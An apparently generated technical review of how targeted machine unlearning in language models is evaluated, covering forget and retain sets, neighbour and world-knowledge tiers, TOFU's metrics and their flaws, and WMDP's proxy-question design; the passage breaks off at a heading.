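# Testing whether machine unlearning is targeted: retain sets, neighbouring knowledge and world-knowledge checks

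## What it means for unlearning to be targeted, and how a graded test checks it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Most of the work discussed here concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across huge collections of text. They also learn things that somebody later wants removed, sometimes for legal reasons. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Other reasons concern safety. For example, a developer may want a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon but can still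 teach biology.

Unlearning is *targeted* if it removes the chosen knowledge and causes little collateral damage, meaning unintended loss of other knowledge or abilities. Checking that the chosen knowledge is gone is fairly easy, but checking for collateral damage is harder because it could affect anything else the model has learned.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

The strict definition starts from the training data $D$. The *forget set* $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence should go, and the *retain set* is the rest, $R = D \setminus F$. Now imagine training a fresh model on $R$ alone. That model is the *retrained reference*. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give two different models, and the definition therefore compares distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if the unlearned model $\Theta'$ has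 the same distribution as the retrained model $\Theta_R$, and approximate if

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

for some chosen distance and tolerance $\tau$. This would settle what counts as targeted. Whatever the retrained reference knows should survive, and whatever it lacks should go.

Almost nobody has the retrained reference for a large model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining is too expensive and that outside auditors cannot access the training data. They fall back on a two-part goal: the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set, and it should keep all other content. Yoon and colleagues prefer to reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict sense and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal, but much of the field uses the looser sense.

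In that looser practice, the forget set is a collection of texts or questions covering the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set covers knowledge the model must keep. Researchers use a retain set for training (to keep the model stable during unlearning), for testing afterwards, or for both, and the choice matters a good deal.

### Why forgetting alone proves nothing

In an invented example, a model has learned the staff directory of a small publishing house, and one employee, Ilse Marant, asks for her details to be removed. A tester asks the model ten questions about her, ten about her colleagues, ten about staff at other publishers and ten about European capitals, then counts the right answers.

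| Model | Ilse Marant | Her colleagues | Other publishers | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| A: answers every question with gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: has lost everyone at the firm | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| C: has lost only Marant | 0 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

A, B and C score the same in the first column, and so would a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. A score of zero may even be too low, because Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained reference model can still give partly correct answers, for instance by guessing a nationality from a name.

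Model A fails the questions about capitals, but model B passes them. Only the questions about colleagues separate B from C, so evaluators test at several distances from the forget set. A *tier* is a group of test questions at roughly one distance. A *neighbour set* holds questions closely related to the target but outside it, and a *world-knowledge check* holds distant questions about general facts or school subjects. Many researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and professional subjects, as the world-knowledge check. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) name the two ways to fail. Model B shows *over-forgetting*, and a model that still reveals Marant's address when the question is rephrased shows *under-forgetting*.

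### Five unlearning methods, and why they spill over

The methods below all fine-tune the finished model, which means they train it a little further, using a new loss. The loss is the number that training reduces. $L(F)$ is the model's average next-token error on the forget set, and $L(R)$ is its average next-token error on the retain set.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training to increase $L(F)$. The error has no upper limit, and the updates stay about as strong after the model has lost an answer as before, so the weights keep changing until the model produces gibberish on every subject. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Qiu and colleagues identify another cause, which is that gradient ascent also raises the error on tokens unrelated to the secret, and these make up most of a forget text.

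*Gradient difference* minimises $-L(F) + L(R)$, which raises the loss on the forget set $F$ while keeping it low on the retain set $R$. The retain term helps preserve knowledge that the retain examples cover, but it gives little protection to knowledge that resembles the forget set and has no counterpart in the retain data.

*KL regularisation* also adds a retain term, but it penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' next-token predictions rather than rewarding correct answers. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Penalising it helps keep the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including the less likely ones, close to the original model's, but only on the retain texts.

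*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) treats each answer in the forget set as a dispreferred one and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a setting. As $\pi_\theta$ shrinks the expression flattens out and the push dies away. Zhang and colleagues prove that collapse comes exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent, which NPO turns into as $\beta$ approaches zero. But slower is a different thing from selective, since nothing in this loss refers to any other knowledge; researchers often add a retain term for that reason. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tried NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B,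 a model that takes images as well as text. Its score for written answers about the targets fell from 59 to 11. Its score on the concepts it should have kept also fell from 59 to 11.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the current activations at one layer, $h_0(x)$ for the original ones and $u$ for a random direction, it minimises

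$$\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|^2.$$

Text on the forbidden subject therefore produces noise inside the model, while retain text produces the same internal activity as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method and found that it worked better with retain data quite unlike the forget data, because similar data taught the model the unwanted material again. The researchers used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With that choice, nothing in the training preserves knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and RMU removed introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous knowledge.

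### What the scores measure

*ROUGE-L* compares wording. Its recall form counts the words in the longest sequence that the model's answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and divides by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "She was born in Lyon in 1971", the answer "She was born in Nice in 1971" scores 6/7, or 0.86, though it gets the city wrong. The one-word answer "Lyon" gets the city right but scores 0.14.

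*Answer probability* measures the probability a model assigns to the correct answer $a$ to question $q$, regardless of what the model writes when asked. Testers usually report $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, to avoid penalising long answers for their length.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of a model's average error per token over a whole text. A perplexity of 10 is roughly equivalent to picking among ten equally likely tokens each time. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) divides the unlearned model's perplexity by the original's, so 1.0 means no change. After RMU had removed hazardous biology and computer security knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was around 10,000 on the forget text, around 100 on harmless text from the same fields, and 1.0 on WikiText. RMU had therefore also made the model much worse at predicting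 harmless text from those fields, which a test on only the forget text and WikiText would have missed.

*Multiple-choice accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right option highest. With four options, guessing gives 25 percent, so a score near that on the forget set suggests that the model doesn't know the answers. Because the model never has to write an answer, this score can miss damage to its writing.

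An *LLM judge* is a second language model that reads each answer and decides whether it conveys the fact. It can recognise paraphrased answers, which ROUGE-L cannot, but it makes mistakes of its own. Peleg and colleagues apply it strictly, counting a fact as forgotten only if no rewording of the prompt elicits it.

### Nearby facts in model editing

Researchers in model editing were testing neighbouring knowledge before language-model unlearning had its own benchmarks. Model editing replaces a stored fact with a chosen new one, whereas unlearning need not supply a replacement. The researchers wanted edits to have *locality*, meaning that an edit changes the target fact and leaves other facts unchanged.

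Early locality tests used questions about an unrelated fact picked at random. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) shows that such tests reveal little. On the zsRE question set, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of the unrelated questions correctly before editing. After editing with any of seven methods, it answered between 23.2 and 24.9 percent correctly. Editing mostly damages knowledge of related subjects, and a random fact is rarely related. The researchers therefore built CounterFact, which includes questions about *neighbours*, meaning other subjects that share the property being edited. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two of the methods also changed the model's answer for Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine. Plain fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new fact every time, but the share of neighbour questions on which the model preferred the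 true answer fell from 83 percent to 10 percent.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that an edit should change some neighbouring facts. If the musician Prince gains a brother, that brother gains Prince as a sibling. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria. Four check that the edit's consequences follow through logical rules, two kinds of chained question (such as the professions of Prince's siblings), and other names for the same person. The other two check that unrelated facts don't change, so Prince must keep his sister Tyka Nelson and his mother. The scores count only questions that GPT-2 had answered correctly before the edit. On facts about the same person that should not have changed, three editing methods averaged 34 to 39 percent, so a single edit lost more than half of them.

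RippleEdits only tests facts within two links of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if editing the capital of France also changed the model's answer about the population of Poland, the benchmark would miss it.

### The inference and its five assumptions

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, applied the idea to unlearning with three tiers: other invented authors, real authors and world facts. They call the tiers "a gradient of relevance" and use the last for "confirming that the unlearning process is targeted". *PreUnlearn* (2026) instead separates damage on the forget set from damage on held-out passages close to it, and RippleBench plots accuracy as a continuous function of distance. Ataee and Triantafillou hope to see $\Delta(F) \gg \Delta(A) \approx \Delta(G)$ inside a model, meaning a large change on the forget text $F$ and small ones on adjacent text $A$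 and general text $G$.

Under all these designs, removal counts as targeted if the forget score falls and no tier's score falls. A fall on some tier is decent evidence of damage, but concluding that there was no damage because no tier's score fell takes five assumptions, by my count.

1. **The line between forget and retain is settled.** Suppose a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues ask whether it should also lose the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels or the films of them. If the tester files the films under "retain" and the person asking wanted them gone, a steady score there records a failure. Cohen and colleagues admit that they know no automatic way to decide which facts an edit should affect. For Peleg and colleagues the difficulty goes deeper: nobody can list "everything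 else", so the choice of retain set ends up defining what the model was supposed to forget.

2. **Damage falls with the kind of distance by which the tiers are ordered.** TOFU gives some support. While gradient difference removed 5 percent of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts. But that is a human ordering by subject. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces side effects to correlations in the model's internal space, which do not always match what people find related. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance in that internal space and found that retain samples closer to the forget set lost more ROUGE-L. Damage may well fall with distance, then, and still turn up in a tier that looks remote to a person. Peleg and colleagues also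 test for closeness of wording and of sentence form, which an ordering by subject leaves out.

3. **The questions in a tier represent that tier.** A few hundred questions stand in for an enormous number of facts and ways of asking about them. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, kept CounterFact's neighbour questions and merely put the edited statement in front of each one. GPT-J edited with ROME, the method introduced alongside CounterFact, had scored 0.79 on the plain questions and now scored 0.33. Some of that drop comes from the odd prompt, since the unedited model also slipped, from 0.83 to 0.63. Even so, the gap between the edited and unedited models widened from 0.04 to 0.30, with the same facts under test.

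4. **The test questions were not themselves protected during training.** In TOFU, gradient difference and KL regularisation draw their retain examples from the same set that later serves as the nearest tier. (The real authors and world facts stay out of training.) Chew and colleagues looked at eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle images and text: five scored models on the very data used in unlearning, and the other three separated training from test data only in part. The difference can be enormous. Peleg and colleagues ran NPO on Llama-3.2-3B and found that accuracy on related retain questions used in training *rose* from 28 to 77 percent. On held-out questions from the same tiers it fell from 36 to 21. WikiText raises a similar worry, since it is both RMU's usual retain data and Ataee and Triantafillou's general text, and their ratio of 1.0 may partly reflect that.

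5. **The score would register the damage.** Maini and colleagues found that ROUGE can drop while the probability of the right answer holds. The reverse can happen too: the right answer grows less likely but stays on top, and ROUGE sees nothing. The form of the question matters as well. When Chew and colleagues applied gradient difference to the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B, its retain score on image questions fell from 72 to 48 in the classification format and rose from 13 to 34 when the model had to write the answer out. Ataee and Triantafillou go further and look inside, at how sensitive each parameter is to a given text. Across 12 unlearning methods, they found that similar forgetting in the answers could go with very different internal changes. I would be careful about calling all of that damage. By their own account a large shift is evidence that the model's structure changed, which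 is some way short of showing that it lost a fact.

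## TOFU: other invented authors, real authors and world facts

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids the dispute over where a forget set ends by using people who do not exist. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in total. An earlier trial with 50 authors and a plain prompt had produced very similar profiles. Most authors were born in the 1970s, especially in 1975, and their book titles often mentioned tides, shadows and whispers. For the final set, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

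They then fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs, or passes through the data. Llama-2-7B's average ROUGE on the questions rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The setting imitates the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget it. It also makes the retrained reference practical, because models learn about these authors only during fine-tuning. The researchers only have to fine-tune the same base model again without the authors to be forgotten.

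The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions), which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data. The remaining authors form the retain set, which researchers use for training during unlearning and for testing afterwards.

### What each tier is for

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports test tiers of 400 questions about other invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts.

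TOFU tests the other invented authors because the model learned about them in the same way as the forgotten ones and has to retain that knowledge. A lower score on them means that the method could not remove the forgotten authors without damaging what the model knew about the others.

Real authors share a subject with the forget set but do not appear in the fine-tuning data. Maini and colleagues expected neighbouring concepts to be entangled in a model's weights. A drop in performance on questions about real authors would mean that the damage had spread from the invented writers to what the model had learned about writers before fine-tuning.

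The world facts questions cover general knowledge, so a lower score on them suggests that the model has lost factual knowledge broadly or can no longer answer questions at all. A tester has to read the answers to find out which.

### The three scores

Every tier gets three scores between 0 and 1, with higher values better. One is ROUGE-L recall. Another is the probability of the right answer, and it takes two forms. For invented authors it is the length-adjusted probability of the full answer. For real authors and world facts the testers treat each question as multiple choice and compute

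$$\frac{P(a_1|q)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i|q)},$$

where $a_1$ is the right option. There are five options, one right and four wrong, according to *EvoMU* (2026).

The remaining score comes from the *truth ratio*, which compares wrong answers with the right one:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer and $A$ is a set of wrong answers in the same sentence pattern. For the invented author Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and a wrong answer replaces this with romance. The researchers use a paraphrase because fine-tuning on one exact sentence inflates that sentence's probability. If the paraphrase has probability 0.5 and the wrong answers average 0.2, then $R$ is 0.4. On the tiers the model should keep, the score is $\max(0, 1-R)$, here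 0.6. It reaches zero once the wrong answers are on average as likely as the paraphrase.

On the forget set, TOFU instead uses the truth ratio to compute *forget quality*, the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the truth ratios of all forget questions in the unlearned model and the retrained reference, and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference between the models, which is more likely when the forget set is small. At the usual 5 percent level, two sets of 400 ratios count as different once the gap exceeds 0.10, while two sets of 40 need a gap of 0.30. Llama-2-7B with no unlearning gets a p-value around $10^{-19}$ on the 10 percent forget set and 0.0005 on the 1 percent set.

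Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that produces gibberish may do well on this test, since it can give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities. They rely on the other tiers to detect such a model.

### Nine numbers into one

Three scores on three tiers make nine numbers, $s_1$ to $s_9$. *Model utility* is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{model utility}=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/s_i}.$$

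A single very low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than the arithmetic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of $9/(10+10)=0.45$ and an arithmetic mean of 0.72.

But the formula treats all tiers alike, so model utility doesn't show whether a method disturbed only similar authors or only general knowledge, although the tiers exist to separate these cases. Suppose all nine scores start at 0.8. If unlearning lowers the three retain scores to 0.6, model utility becomes $9/(6/0.8+3/0.6)=0.72$. If it instead lowers the three world-fact scores to 0.6, model utility is again 0.72.

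Real runs show a worse problem. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports all nine scores for eleven unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives some of these scores, averaged over five runs with the 5 percent forget set. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length.

| | ROUGE, other invented authors | ROUGE, real authors | ROUGE, world facts | Model utility |
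|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.637 |
| Gradient difference | 0.529 | 0.153 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| NPO | 0.590 | 0.751 | 0.846 | 0.631 |
| SimNPO | 0.668 | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.653 |
| RMU | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

After NPO, the model's answers about the authors it should have retained were much worse, and its answers about real authors were clearly worse. Model utility barely changed because rises in other metrics offset the falls in ROUGE. The multiple-choice probability of the right answer rose from 0.41 to 0.50 for real authors and from 0.48 to 0.55 for world facts, and truth-ratio scores rose for both. After SimNPO, model utility was higher than in the untouched model.

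The harmonic mean makes this kind of trade easy because it is most sensitive to low scores. In the table, the untouched model's lowest score is the probability for real authors, at 0.409, and its highest is ROUGE on the retain set. Lowering the probability score by 0.1 would cut model utility by 0.034, while lowering retain ROUGE by 0.1 would cut it by only 0.005. Model utility is therefore least sensitive to a score on the retain set, the nearest tier, where damage is most likely.

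Block and colleagues conclude that model utility is unreliable and prefer the harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores, which for NPO falls from 0.948 to 0.713. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) had the same problem. The utility of one of their models rose from 0.627 to 0.690 after unlearning, and they switched to the plain average of ROUGE over the three tiers. Both changes remove the misleading rises, but readers still need the separate scores to see which tier was damaged.

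### What the tiers showed

The best-known result from TOFU is the gradient-difference run on Llama-2-7B mentioned earlier, in which ROUGE fell sharply on the retain set, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. Maini and colleagues interpret this as *knowledge entanglement*, meaning that a model cannot easily forget one thing without forgetting others that resemble it. They add that machine learning methods are built to generalise, so it would be unsurprising if unlearning invented biographies made a model answer questions about Barack Obama wrongly.

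In other runs, the curves for all the tiers fell together to very low values, and the models wrote gibberish whatever the question. This could happen after only two epochs, and training on retain data did not always prevent it. After two epochs of KL regularisation, a Llama-2-7B model was asked what came next in the career of Raven Marais, an invented author. It began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running". The world-fact tier makes this kind of collapse obvious.

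The amount of collateral damage a tester reports also depends on the epoch at which the run stops. With gradient difference, model utility first dropped steeply while forget quality improved, then rose again as forget quality decayed.

The 2024 scores are out of date as a measure of what unlearning can do. None of the four methods tested then got forget quality above 0.01 on the 1 percent forget set with Llama-2-7B. With Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues now reach 0.97 on that set and 0.72 on the 10 percent set. Their average ROUGE across the tiers stays at about 0.94, the same as their retrained reference model.

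The order of damage has not held in every experiment. In the runs by Block and colleagues, gradient difference reduced ROUGE most on real authors, and almost as much on world facts as on the other invented authors (the retain set). Four of their eleven methods reduced ROUGE more on real authors than on the retain set. World facts never lost the most, so the order partly holds, but real authors do not reliably lose less than the other invented authors.

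Retain training may explain part of the reversal. Gradient difference keeps training the model on the retained authors during unlearning, but not on the real authors. The 2024 run's five epochs of unlearning may have been too few for this to show, whereas the newer run lasted twenty. Retain training cannot be the whole explanation, because NPO usually includes a retain term too and still damaged the tiers in the expected order.

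### Distance, source and format

The tiers in TOFU differ in several ways besides distance, so a drop that shrinks from tier to tier may not be an effect of distance alone.

| Tier | Where the model learned the answers | Probability score | Right answer in the truth ratio | Used in training during unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors | Fine-tuning on TOFU | Full answer | Paraphrase | Yes, in many methods |
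| Real authors | Pretraining | Multiple choice | Original wording | No |
| World facts | Pretraining | Multiple choice | Original wording | No |

The source of the knowledge is the most serious of these. The model learned about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning. It learned about real authors and world facts during pretraining, probably from many documents. Unlearning might simply undo recent fine-tuning, whatever its subject. Scores on the retain set would then fall while scores on the other tiers held steady, even if nearness in subject played no part. To separate the two explanations, TOFU would need another tier, such as invented facts about geography that the model learned in the same fine-tuning as the authors. If scores on those facts fell as far as scores on the retain set, recency would be the better explanation.

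The comparison between real authors and world facts is cleaner because the model learned both in pretraining and both are scored in the same format. In the 2024 run, scores fell more on real authors than on world facts. This is decent evidence that a question's subject affects how much is lost, though it rests on only 217 questions.

The question sets also differ in how similar their sentences are. The questions about invented authors all came from one prompt and have similar sentence forms. Chang and Lee later tested this similarity as an alternative explanation for retain-set damage.

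The sizes of the drops are hard to compare because the sets are scored differently. The probability score on the retain set measures how likely the model finds a sentence it has memorised, while the scores on real authors and world facts measure how it divides its probability among five options. Before unlearning, the model tested by Block and colleagues scored 0.99 on the retain set, 0.41 on real authors and 0.48 on world facts, but this does not mean that it knew invented authors twice as well as real ones. For the same reason, a fall of 0.1 on the retain set is not equivalent to a fall of 0.1 on either of the other sets.

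ROUGE is calculated the same way on every tier, but the score a model can get without knowing the answers differs between tiers. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the invented authors before it had learned anything about them, because answers repeat words from the question and follow predictable patterns. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that their retrained reference for the 5 percent forget set, given the question and the preceding words of the answer, predicted the next token correctly 61 percent of the time for authors it had not been trained on. A retain score of 0.53, like that of gradient difference in the table above, may therefore reflect much less knowledge than it appears to.

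In an example from Qin and colleagues, one unlearned model was asked for the name of a crime writer from Santiago who belonged to the retain set. It repeated the reference sentence but replaced Jaime Vasquez with Luis Marcelo Garcia, and the answer still had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.86.

Finally, the retain questions may have been used as training data during unlearning. Gradient difference draws one random retain example for each forget example. Over five epochs with the 5 percent forget set, that makes 1,000 draws from 3,800 retain pairs, so unlearning trains on at most about a quarter of them. The share is at most about 5 percent with the 1 percent set, but it can exceed half with the 10 percent set, where there are 2,000 draws from 3,600 pairs. The retain tier therefore becomes an easier test as the forget set grows, even though larger removals do more damage and need a stricter test. Peleg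 and colleagues have since measured how much scores on trained and held-out retain questions can differ.

Recent learning could make the retain tier look more fragile than its subject matter alone would, while rehearsal and the high ROUGE floor make it look sturdier. TOFU provides no way to measure the combined effect of these biases.

TOFU also wasn't designed to include relationships between its invented authors, such as teaching or marriage, so the nearest tier holds facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones but few that are connected to them. A later benchmark, PISTOL, links its invented entities through contracts for this reason.

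### What 117 questions can detect

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the world-fact questions correctly. If the 117 questions are a random sample of all such questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/117}=0.037$, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points either way. At the same accuracy, the margin is about 8 points for the 100 questions about real authors and about 4 points for the 400 about other invented authors. Treating the world-fact scores before and after unlearning as separate samples gives a margin of about 10 points for the difference between them, because both scores have sampling error.

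But the scores come from the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many easy ones, that raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. What remains uncertain depends only on the questions whose answers changed. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right among $n$ questions, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

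Suppose the model answered 94 questions correctly before unlearning and 88 after, a fall of 5 points. If six right answers became wrong and no wrong answers became right, the margin of error is about 4 points, and the fall is probably real. In an exact test, if losses and gains were equally likely, all six changes would go the same way only 3 percent of the time. If instead the model lost sixteen right answers and gained ten, the margin is 8.5 points, and chance alone would produce an imbalance that large about a third of the time. The tier averages are the same in both cases, so a paired comparison needs the results for each question.

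Pairing cannot reveal damage to facts that the questions don't cover. If unlearning erased a random 1 percent of the facts a model knew, the probability that the model would still correctly answer all 94 questions it got right before would be $0.99^{94}$, or 39 percent. Unlearning could also erase everything the model knew about one subject, such as the rivers of Central Asia, without affecting its answer to any question in the tier.

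It also doesn't account for random variation between unlearning runs. When Kim and colleagues ran SimNPO three times on Llama-3.2-3B with the 5 percent forget set, average ROUGE over the tiers was 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The sampling error from the questions is small compared with that spread.

### How researchers use TOFU in 2025 and 2026

TOFU is still among the most widely used benchmarks for unlearning in language models (*UnlearningSoup*, 2026). Many researchers now run it through the shared software framework described in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which three of TOFU's creators helped build. The framework combines nine unlearning methods with sixteen evaluation measures and also covers two other benchmarks, MUSE and WMDP. It replaces the original Llama-2 and Phi models with Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and supplies retrained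 reference models. Because the original benchmark tests models on the same questions used in fine-tuning, Dorna and colleagues added paraphrased questions in their own experiments.

They also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on material containing the facts in the 10 percent forget set, in varied forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A good metric should give higher values to the models that know the facts. *Faithfulness* is the probability that it ranks a random model with the knowledge above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance level.

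They then used about 400 unlearned models to test whether a metric's scores remain reliable after a model is changed. In the relearning test, they trained each unlearned model on the forget set again. If its score rises faster than that of a retrained reference given the same training, the unlearned model probably still had some of the knowledge and the metric had not detected it. In the quantization test, they stored the model's weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge and should not make the score jump.

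| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Dorna and colleagues compared twelve metrics and found *extraction strength* the best overall. It depends on how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. The truth ratio was the most faithful, but they had changed its formula to the paraphrase's share of the combined probability of right and wrong answers. For the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the new formula gives 0.71 and the 2024 formula gives 0.6.

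All twelve metrics measure what remains of the forget set. Dorna and colleagues did not deliberately damage neighbouring knowledge to test whether the retain, real-author and world-fact scores would detect it. They used utility only as a filter before the stress tests, discarding models that had lost more than 20 percent of it. In about a fifth of pairs, ROUGE ranked a model that had never learned the facts above one that had. ROUGE may also misrank models on the retain tier, because questions about retained authors look just like questions about forgotten ones.

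Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods, with SimNPO first and RMU a close second. NPO scored 0.99 out of 1 on their utility measure, which combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers on the forget set. Given what Block and colleagues found behind NPO's steady model utility, readers would need the tier scores before concluding that NPO does little damage. Dorna and colleagues also report that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

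Later papers use the name "model utility" for several formulas. *KUDA* (2026) uses it for a harmonic mean of six measures taken from another evaluation scheme. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) adds the fluency of answers to forget questions to TOFU's nine numbers, so that collapse into gibberish lowers the score. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) keeps the original formula but reports the percentage drop from the score before unlearning, which makes different base models easier to compare.

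Smaller changes can matter as much. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities in the truth ratio, while the 2024 formula uses the arithmetic mean. If the paraphrase has probability 0.2 and the five wrong answers have 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.10 with the arithmetic mean and 0.31 with the geometric mean.

Researchers have also used TOFU in settings its designers did not cover. *Co-LMLM* (2026) applies it to a language model that keeps facts in an external store, where unlearning means deleting entries without further training. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses it for a series of removal requests and measures utility and forget quality after the last one, so the results include any accumulated damage from earlier requests.

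Tuning now accounts for some of the largest differences between published results. On Llama-3.1-8B with the 5 percent forget set, Kim and colleagues report an average ROUGE of 0.94 over the tiers after RMU, while Block and colleagues report 0.01. Block and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best forget quality, 0.53, whereas Kim and colleagues' version reached only 0.14. Neither ROUGE average is enough to call RMU targeted or destructive.

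Using the tiers to choose a method's settings can also compromise them as a test. In the study of repeated requests, the researchers choose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of model utility and forget quality after the final request. Model utility is calculated from the same three tiers later used to judge the method, so the real-author and world-fact questions affect which model is selected, even though they are not in the training data. Dorna and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed rule on which metrics may guide tuning and which should be reserved for the final evaluation.

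## WMDP: exam subjects close to the hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests the removal of real knowledge that models learn in pretraining. Unlike TOFU, it therefore has no reference model that can be retrained with little compute, and its forget set has no clear boundary. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) and 408 on chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

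A public exam on building weapons would help attackers, so *The WMDP Benchmark* tests knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies next to it or forms part of it. The paper sorts knowledge into three levels. A model should keep general science, unlearning should remove the specialist knowledge that WMDP tests, and the ability to build a weapon should disappear with that specialist knowledge. The forget test therefore covers neighbours of the real target. To check that unlearning the specialist knowledge also reduces more dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a private set of more dangerous questions, and unlearning lowered scores on those too.

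MMLU tests the knowledge that should remain after unlearning, both close to the hazardous subjects and more general. Virology and college biology are the neighbours of biosecurity, and computer security and college computer science are the neighbours of cybersecurity. All 57 subjects together serve as the world-knowledge check. MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in multi-turn conversations, tests whether the model can still write.

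None of these questions is used in training. The forget text consists of research papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions and passages on offensive security from GitHub. The retain text is WikiText, so the neighbouring subjects do not get the rehearsal that helps preserve performance on TOFU's retain tier. The researchers also collected and released retain texts closer to the two fields, but did not use them. Those texts might not have protected the nearest subjects. The biology collection leaves out papers that match keywords from the biosecurity questions, and the search terms for the computing collection cover databases, operating systems and web development but not security.

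### Two versions of the results

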